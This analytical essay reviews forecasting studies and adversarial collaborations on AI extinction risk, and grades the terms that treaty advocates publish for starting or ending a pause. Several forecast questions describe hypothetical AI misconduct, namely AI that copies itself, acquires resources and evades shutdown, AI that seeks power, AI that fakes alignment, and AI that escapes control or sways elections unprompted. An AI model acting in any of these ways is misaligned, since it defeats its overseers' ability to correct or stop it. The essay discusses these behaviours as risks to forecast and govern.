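The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also found those questions informative, but their two highest-scoring questions were about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts had named a sign of failed alignment, and ten had named a concrete harm. The superforecasters would worry slightly less if no aligned general AI existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that there would be no general AI at all.

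These rankings are fragile. No difference between any two questions within a group was statistically significant, and most of the lockout question's score among superforecasters comes from one person. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which scores 25% of their maximum. The other seven scored about 0.5% of their maximum on average, and three of them would not change their forecasts at all. Without that one answer, the interview questions would still score about six times as high as the popular ones, instead of nine.

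### Would anyone have changed sides?

The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, so it would have to rise about twentyfold to reach a reversal threshold of 5%. Two questions had multipliers in double figures, but each of those multipliers depends on a single respondent. The largest multiplier among the other questions was 3.2, which would raise the estimate from 0.25% to 0.8%. The experts started at an average of 16.8%. The most reassuring result among their top questions, reaching 2050 without developers having had to shut down a power-seeking AI, would lower that to about 10%. With a 5% threshold, a typical member of either group would therefore keep their stance whichever way a typical question resolved.

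Combinations of events moved forecasts more than single events did. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under all sixteen combinations of four questions, starting from an average of 0.94%. Their estimate would rise to 6.2% if cheap extinction-level pathogens proved feasible and AI also killed a million people without an effective response. They gave that pair of events a 2.8% chance. If all four bad events happened, including the lockout and the power-seeking AI, their estimate would reach about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. A sceptic with similar views could honestly offer a combination of events as an entry condition, but could hardly offer any one of them alone.

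The experts' questions about 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, while those about 2030 averaged 0.6%. This difference remained when the researchers removed any one question or person. People who are very worried about AI therefore expected to learn the most from events that may come after the harm they fear. The superforecasters, who have less reason to hurry, found near and distant questions about equally useful.

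### Three of the questions in full

**The lockout question** resolves "yes" if at least one of five things happens by 2030:

- In one country, AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or block domestic owners from assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- In a liberal democracy, they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cause officials to throw out their votes.
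- They restrict the movements of more than 3% of residents for three months, for example through flight bans or cancelled passports.
- They restrict lawful internet use for more than 10% of the population for three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

The expert who proposed this also required significant harm and an inadequate response, but the written question omits both. Overzealous fraud checks might be enough for it to resolve "yes". McCaslin and colleagues mention for comparison that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019 and 2020, and 1% of Britain's population is under 700,000. The question might resolve "yes" if banks handed that work to AI and were slow to release the money.

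A government could also order the lockout. An advocate would probably see that as a reason for stronger limits on AI. Dean Ball, who fears tyranny more than rogue machines, might see it as a reason not to give governments control of the technology. The same event would then increase their disagreement, even if both became more worried about AI.

**The mass-deaths question** resolves "yes" only if AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050, in one incident or a related series within a year. A panel must also find that no human in charge of the systems intended the deaths. Within two years, experts must judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the following three years by less than 10%.

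**The aligned-AI question** resolves "yes" if no AI system passes all four of its tests by 2070. To pass, a system must average 90% on an exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. A panel must also find that it does well on the best available alignment tests. Finally, leading safety researchers' median confidence that the system is aligned, and not pretending to be, must reach 75%, with fewer than a tenth of them below 50%.

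| Standard | Lockout | Mass deaths | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | Partly met: exact thresholds, but no resulting stance | Partly met: no resulting stance | Partly met: no resulting stance |
| Independent observation | Partly met: whether AI made the decision may be visible only in a bank's or ministry's files | Partly met: the experts are unnamed | Partly met: the panel is unnamed |
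| Resolution in time | Partly met: too late if the harm is irreversible from 2028 | Not met: the observation is already a catastrophe, and the verdict may take two more years | Partly met: "yes" can't come before 2070, though "no" could come much sooner |
| Equal treatment | Met: superforecasters gave it 16% and experts 37% | Partly met: only superforecasters rated it | Met: superforecasters gave it 34% and experts 46% |

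All three lose a mark for not stating a stance, but this isn't a criticism of the study, which was about risk. The mass-deaths question shows a harder trade-off because it is the superforecasters' most informative question but comes too late.

An advocate might say they would lift a ban once an aligned general AI existed, but the ban would prevent anyone from building one to test. Their condition for lifting it would need to rely on evidence that researchers could gather from weaker systems or from theory.

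### How far to trust the stated updates

The experts, whom McCaslin and colleagues found through their funders and networks, were unusually worried about extinction. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in an earlier tournament run by the same institute put it at 3%. The superforecasters in the surveys were all sceptical, so nobody can tell whether the two groups differed because of their expertise, forecasting skill or starting beliefs.

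By default, interviewers also asked for events that would raise the person's estimate, and they asked for reassuring events only when the estimate was already very high. These questions suit a search for entry conditions. But becoming more worried doesn't change the stance of someone who already wants a treaty, so the study collected far fewer candidates for exit conditions.

A more basic problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. The superforecasters gave their one-minute and 20-minute answers two months apart, and for the questions about 2030, the correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.03. In the one-minute answers, every respondent gave zero value to a question about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years, but in the 20-minute answers it ranked second among the near-term questions. The person responsible for the lockout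 question's high score gave it 25% of their maximum, but had earlier given it 1.8%. For the questions about later dates, the correlation was 0.99, so some of these judgments were stable, though three of the six questions changed rank.

People can disagree about whether an event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why a warning shot would make experts more worried, since it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this type of incident to provoke a useful reaction. In the institute's other study, worried participants said that escalating incidents with many deaths would lower their risk estimates, largely because governments might then act. Someone who reasons this way could begin supporting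 a treaty after a disaster while reporting a lower risk than before, and a survey that tracked only risk estimates would count that person as reassured.

Nobody has yet compared the stated updates with real ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again as the questions start to resolve in 2030. Their own data contain one small hint. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers thought that recent events or the exercise of working through the scenarios might explain the increases. In those few months, these two changed their estimates more than the group expected to change its own in response to most of the listed events.

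### Larger panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a much bigger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Because LEAP returns to the same people, it can record whether individuals change their views. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier of how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point either way, and 11% moved down by more than that. LEAP measured these changes but did not link them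 to any event that the forecasters had named beforehand.

LEAP comes closer to the conditional trees when it asks for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance of AI causing one by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The speed of progress would decide the stance of someone with those estimates and a threshold of 5%. But "rapid" means that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, and advocates want a treaty before anyone could confirm that.

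The forecast in the same survey was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. The question was worded clearly enough that two strangers would have reached the same verdict. But a sceptic who had promised to rethink if a government ever stepped in like this would have had to decide whether the promise covered the question's intent or only its exact wording.

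A later survey covered the benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. So rapid progress raises both the danger that a treaty would address and the benefits lost by slowing AI. Someone who moved from 2% to 10% might also raise their reversal threshold, and could end up on the same side of it as before. LEAP collected these estimates in separate surveys and did not ask panellists to weigh them against each other.

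AI forecasters could greatly reduce the time and effort this work takes. Interviews, question writing and conditional forecasts took McCaslin and colleagues well over a year, and the experts were less keen to rate questions than to suggest them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week and estimate how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. Even a perfect forecaster could tell a sceptic only how much an event should change their mind, and the sceptic would still have to say whether it would.

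None of these projects includes a question about which observations would reverse a person's position on a treaty. Neither does the Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, which Brandt and Segal describe in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*. Its respondents predicted how AI and its governance would affect the global order in 2035. LEAP could fill the gap with little extra work, because its panellists already do the harder part, which is forecasting the events. It would need to ask them whether they support a binding limit today, and whether they still would after each event they have forecast.

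## Structured debates between people who disagree about AI risk

McCaslin and colleagues questioned people one at a time, so none of them had to answer an opponent. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on the kinds of evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues tried this method on AI risk in the study that supplied the two illustrative forecasters, at 1% and 25%.

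In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, specialists and superforecasters spent four months debating threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views. The median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that the sides had not engaged for long enough, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the new study partly to test this.

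### Eight weeks in 2023

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. From 1 April to 31 May 2023, the two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

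The two groups came to understand each other fairly well. When asked at the end for the other side's best arguments, each group gave much the same list as the other side gave for itself. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard and that companies had reasons to be careless.

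The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how much their forecasts would have changed from following the news alone.

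The journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. According to its abstract, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, neither group changed its long-term risk estimates. This is true of the sceptics' median but less true of the concerned group's, which fell by five points. Most of the sceptics did change their forecasts, but five raised theirs and four lowered theirs (not counting one who corrected a typing error), so the median hardly moved.

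### Two lists with little in common

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four. The table shows some of the questions that ranked highest for one group or the other, all due by 2030. Every figure is a group median. The medians before the event were about 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

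| Question | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if "yes" | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election, unprompted | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2% | 20% |
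| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| A panel accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

Only one of the 37 questions, the one about a theoretical solution to alignment, would move the median member of either group across a reversal threshold of 5%. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2%. The question has two weaknesses as an exit condition. The concerned team would choose the panel, and a 5% chance is below the 8% that an advocate starting at 25% should offer under the rule of thumb for equal treatment.

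The lists differ because the groups are unsure about different things. Many sceptics doubt that AI could kill everyone or would try to, so they would learn from new lethal technology or from an AI that seized power for itself. Most of the concerned group already expect AI to become that dangerous, and want to know whether anyone can align it. They also give more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics want demonstrations, so even a proof that convinced every alignment researcher would not change the median sceptic's mind.

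Some events would push people in opposite directions. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

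The best shared question was about evaluators. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would narrow the disagreement more than any other question, if its ten-minute and hour-long versions count as one. But it would narrow the 22.7-point gap between Blake and Yael, the median pair, by only about one point on average. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators found these abilities, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that they will. If they did, some concerned participants would conclude that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be relieved that the tests had caught it. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the evaluators finding nothing, in which case the concerned group's median would drop to 22.8%.

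The expected convergence also depends on whose probability for the event is used. Flint (an alias), a sceptic who puts AI risk at 1.1%, gives the event a 1% chance. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, gives it 55%. Using a compromise probability of 10%, the researchers calculate that the answer can be expected to remove 23% of the pair's disagreement. The figure rises to 27% with Flint's probability but falls to about 2% with Riley's, so Riley would expect the answer to make almost no difference.

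One sceptic, James, pointed out that a "yes" might mean "Yes, but only barely", with no AI outside a laboratory and nobody harmed. People who think AI is safe probably imagine a case like this when they read the question, while people who think it is dangerous probably imagine something much worse, so their conditional forecasts would describe different events.

Scientists who compare theories of consciousness have had a related problem. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, researchers from one adversarial collaboration explain that every theory needs to make a prediction about each experiment. This can push the teams towards tests that matter little to some of the theories. The evaluators' question has a somewhat similar problem, because it is about what AI can do, while Flint and Riley disagree mainly about what AI would want.

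### Waiting for one's own side

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For superforecasters, this meant other superforecasters, and for the concerned group, it meant alignment researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people may defer to their peers, or may reason that if people they trust have changed their minds by 2030, those people must have seen surprising new evidence. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but could not tell the two apart.

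If the institute is right, the high scores are easy to understand. A trusted colleague's opinion in 2030 will reflect everything they have learned by then, including things nobody thought to ask about, while a question about a single event covers only that event. Asking about that opinion also avoids the problem of many small pieces of evidence, because the colleague adds them up.

Someone who promises to support a treaty once superforecasters are worried has not said what evidence should worry them. Nine of the 11 sceptics are superforecasters themselves, so if each waits for the others, they could all remain sceptical while the evidence builds up. An advocate who relies on the panel of five alignment researchers is partly waiting for Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, to change his mind.

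The answer may not matter to the other camp either. Seven of the nine sceptics who forecast the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, reasoned that these researchers think very differently and have not convinced him so far, so a change in their views need not change his. The concerned group were a little more open to the sceptics' experts.

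Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried, and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both think the alignment researchers probably won't become less worried, the study's method predicts that learning the answer will leave Riley and Claire further apart.

An answer such as "I would change my mind if my peers did" is more useful if the person giving it also says what they expect would persuade those peers. A panel chosen by both camps would also help, because neither camp could then dismiss its members as the other side's experts.

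### The same response to 1% and 25%

One sceptic wanted the same policy response whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, which separated the argument about risk from the argument about policy.

The remark fits the sceptics' forecasts better than their headline figure suggests. The median sceptic gave existential catastrophe about a 0.1% chance, but gave a 1% chance to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median for the latter was 32%. A treaty would also be meant to prevent deaths on that scale, so a sceptic with typical forecasts and this participant's threshold would already want a strong response. They could then oppose a treaty only because they thought it too costly or unlikely to work, and more evidence of danger would not address either objection.

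This was one person, who did not say which response they had in mind. It might have been mandatory testing rather than a ban. The researchers did not ask the other 21 participants for their thresholds.

They did ask about something close to a treaty, an enforced international agreement to pause AI research for at least six months. The concerned group gave it a 5% chance by 2030, and their median estimate of catastrophe would fall to 9% if it happened. The sceptics gave it a 3% chance, and their estimate would fall from 0.10% to 0.09%. Part of the concerned group's drop may come from what they would learn about governments from such an agreement, rather than from the effects of the pause itself. But on these figures, a typical sceptic would see almost no benefit in the pause, at least for preventing extinction, even if everyone complied.

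The forecasts can also mislead because they account for expected regulation. Several concerned participants lowered theirs in 2023 because they had come to expect it. The case for a limit depends on how dangerous AI would be without one, and these participants may not have revised their view of that. If an advocate's estimate falls from 25% to 18% because governments seem likely to act, the drop is no reason to stop asking them to act.

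The groups were also closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Some sceptics therefore oppose a treaty only for now, and signs of a much shorter timetable would be a natural entry condition for them.

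### Two days at Georgetown

The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's CSET. Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, and Sayash Kapoor attended with Nicholas Carlini, who later wrote the essay's first draft. According to a note at the end of the essay in Asterisk, they were "all quite surprised" when they looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none.

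They had looked for events to which the two sides gave different probabilities, as a good mind-change condition requires. If two people give an event the same probability, its likelihood ratio between their views is 1, and neither has any reason to move towards the other when it happens. For example, both teams expect AI models to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, so another report of hidden misalignment would be bad news but wouldn't show which team was right.

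This is a serious problem for any condition due within a few years. Such a condition can have a clear threshold and an independent judge, and resolve well before any harm, yet still provide no evidence about the disagreement it was meant to settle. Two or three uneventful years would not show that Kapoor is right, nor would rapid progress on benchmarks show that Larsen is. Before publishing a condition, its proposer can ask an opponent how likely it is to be met. If the opponent's probability matches the proposer's, the condition needs replacing.

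A near-term condition may still work. Three people searched for only two days, and the groups in the 2023 study did disagree about the near future, putting the probability of the evaluators' finding at 25% and 1%. They disagreed most about whether AI would escape human control, while much of the agreement in the joint essay is about test scores and the pace of adoption. A reader who commented on the essay proposed asking what happens if AI does 60–70% of AI research by 2027 but humans still supply the creative ideas. That question is closer to the dispute, though someone would have to define a creative idea.

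Although their forecasts still differ, everyone on both teams supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more openness from AI companies. None of these is a binding limit on AI, but the teams' agreement suggests that negotiators need not wait for a consensus about superintelligence.

### Does hearing the argument change anyone's mind?

At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's beliefs before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both times. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment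 if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. The results depended heavily on how much people had heard before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
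| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' figure comes from two people, so it is no evidence that debate reassures experts. The pattern above it is more convincing. An argument should move people most when it is new to them, since those who know it well have already taken it into account.

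The study has no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, which is evidence that the audience's views changed but isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

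They also did not ask about a treaty. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% already agreed before Soares spoke. Someone who moves from 50% to 70% has not crossed a threshold that most advocates or sceptics would recognise.

Experts who only read the arguments seem to move even less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for their opinions before and after they read articles about AI safety. The experts mostly liked the articles, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

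### What opponents in other fields report

Opponents in adversarial collaborations often change their views little, even when they can run an experiment. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) wrote to 87 people involved in 18 such projects, on subjects from loss aversion to parapsychology. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, mainly because they had to agree on every choice of method, but serious conflicts were rare.

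About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave an answer that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One scholar thought people seldom change their minds but "just open them a little wider". Another said that the data had supported their own model and that the other team "were slow to come around".

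These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. They also come from projects that ended with data, whereas the AI participants had no experiment to run and most of their questions will not resolve until 2030. By the standards of other fields, their collaboration has finished the design stage and is waiting for results.

### Worldview, motives or missing evidence

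Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing if they all know one another's current probabilities and know that everyone is rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the weak assumption is that they start from the same beliefs. The participants in 2023 clearly didn't. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived.

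A rough calculation shows how much a sceptic's starting estimate limits the effect of new evidence. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% thinks that the concerned group's outlook, with its 25% risk, may be right. They can give that outlook a weight of at most 0.4%, because 0.4% of 25% is already 0.1%. If evaluators then find the dangerous abilities, which the concerned group thought 25% likely and the sceptics 1%, the likelihood ratio is 25. The weight rises to about 9% and the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe to 2.3%, still below a 5% threshold. A second, independent event with the same ratio would raise the estimate to about 18%.

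So a difference in worldview can explain why one alarming discovery would not be enough to persuade the sceptics, but two could still persuade them. Eight weeks of discussion provided none, so missing evidence is the simplest explanation for the lack of change in views in 2023. The Harvard results also fit this explanation, since the people whose views changed most were those who hadn't heard the arguments before.

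Motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion one already wants, is harder to assess. Karger and colleagues suspect something like it in the 2022 tournament, where they think people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first pattern could also arise without motivated reasoning, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would make the same forecasts.

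Experiments in other areas have had mixed results. The Wharton School page also summarises five experiments by Clark, Kerry and colleagues, in which people read scientific abstracts that were identical except for their conclusions. People offended by a conclusion were more likely to call the abstract incomprehensible or to find fault with the research. But *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which tested over 6,000 Americans, found that conservatism and political extremism were each at most weakly associated with failing to follow the evidence.

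*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that even people who believe conspiracy theories change their minds when a chatbot answers their particular reasons with facts, and that the effect is substantial and durable. The chatbot can look up facts about past events, but there are no such facts yet to settle whether people will control superintelligence.

The 2023 participants recorded what they would believe if each event happened, before they had any reason to explain it away, so their motives are testable. If evaluators announce the finding and the median sceptic moves to 1%, the sceptics were waiting for evidence, as they said. Motivated reasoning will look more likely if they stay at 0.1% and start to question the test.

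## Conditions published by advocates of an AI treaty or prohibition

At the researchers' request, the participants in the 2023 study wrote down what would change their minds. Some campaigners have chosen to publish such conditions themselves.

The five proposals graded here come from people who want a pause or a binding limit on advanced AI and have said in writing when it should start or end. They are a petition, a campaign platform, a draft agreement, a treaty with a trigger and a forecaster's essay, chosen because each form allows a different amount of detail. Advocates who have published no terms are not included, so the grades are probably higher than they would be for advocates as a whole.

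### Consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. These are minimum conditions, so a signatory could still oppose superintelligence after both were met without contradicting the statement.

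The signatories also seem to have different tests in mind. Hardin (2026) quotes several of them in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that "we could neither understand nor control". If so, scientists could never truthfully agree that it was controllable. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wants "developers and their funders" to know that the technology can't escape, which would leave the judgment to the companies.

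Public support is easier to define, because the institute released an American poll with the Statement. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently by counting everyone outside the 5%. The institute could prevent such loose readings by tying its condition to one poll question and one percentage, and listing the countries to be polled. The two conditions may also overlap, since many of the 64% would presumably drop their objection once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable.

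The Statement partly meets all four standards. On a generous reading, two strangers would look for the same evidence, a survey of scientists and an opinion poll. But the Statement gives no threshold, list of scientists, date, or indication of how likely the signatories think such a consensus is.

### Proof of safety

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The group originally wanted every UN member to sign a treaty. By 2026 its volunteers were asking Congress for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, as *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* recounts. In its proposal and in PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, the group describes the end of the pause in four ways. Development could resume:

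- when "we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control"
- if "their safety can be guaranteed"
- "when building provably safe AI becomes possible"
- once there is a "good enough consensus" that people know how to develop aligned AI of any power

These conditions could be met decades apart. A mathematical proof would be the easiest to check, because a computer can verify every step. But a proof shows only that a system meets a written specification, and nobody has written "does not harm people" as mathematics. A company could prove something about its model that had little to do with safety. Scientists might reach a consensus without a proof, as they have about the safety of most bridges. Neither a proof nor a consensus would establish democratic control, which PauseAI wants even for an AI that people know how to control.

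PauseAI takes the sceptics' main fear seriously. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that alarm about AI could grow until all development became taboo, and publishes resumption terms to prevent that. It also admits that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". These positions are consistent, but a reader needs to know whether PauseAI puts the chance of a solution at 50% or 1%, because 1% is below the 8% minimum for an advocate who starts at 25%.

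PauseAI would let an international agency approve some larger training runs during the pause so that researchers could learn from them. But approval would require assurance that those runs were safe, which is partly what the researchers would be trying to find out. PauseAI's wording about consensus is the most usable of the four, and judged by that wording, it gets the same marks as the Statement.

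### Who could lift the limits in MIRI's drafts

MIRI has published two sets of terms. The earlier, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, would last indefinitely, with a review conference in Geneva every three years. It contains two very different routes to relaxing the rules. In one, the agency's staff can propose a higher limit on training runs, and a majority of the council members present can accept it. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and needs ten for a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

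Six governments could allow much larger training runs, but lifting the ban on superintelligence itself would take an amendment, which any one country could block. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a system with that ability would be illegal even if everybody trusted it never to try.

A country may withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it then tried to build superintelligence.

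MIRI's technical governance team later rewrote the terms as an agreement led by two countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start with an executive council of just the United States and China, so that few parties would have to agree to a change. They also suggest grounds for lifting the restrictions:

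- a strong field of alignment research with a "years-long track record" of solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

They write that the conditions "may include" these and that the details "remain open to debate". World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. Dean Ball similarly predicted, in the debate that Shapira hosted, that a safety regulator's remit would grow to cover job losses, so that threatened industries could use it to block change. A government that wanted to keep the ban for economic reasons could cite MIRI's list.

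Scher and colleagues acknowledge more uncertainty in a version for a 2026 conference. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for a long one. They also admit that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project abroad against that of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Such a project would be a reason to leave the agreement even if nobody had solved alignment.

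The track record is the most promising of the four grounds, because outsiders could count successes. But the research needs funding, and *A Tentative Draft* makes contributions to safety research voluntary, although it requires members to fund the agency's regular budget. Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 2* (2026), criticises a similar gap in a proposed American moratorium on data centres that would last until Congress passed safeguards. He argues that if lawmakers want the safeguards, their bill should contain them. Advocates who would lift a ban once alignment research succeeds should likewise make funding for that research compulsory.

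MIRI's terms partly meet all four standards. They name a judge, unlike the Statement and PauseAI's wording about consensus. But they don't require the council to publish its reasons, and the review conferences have no power to end the treaty by default.

### Limits that start at a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. Companies could keep developing general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a set figure, for example 0.002% a year.

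A sceptic who thinks AI will never come near that point could sign without giving up much, because they would expect the limits never to apply, while an advocate who thinks AI is close to it would expect the limits to apply soon. No other proposal in the sample lets the two sides sign the same text while disagreeing about the danger.

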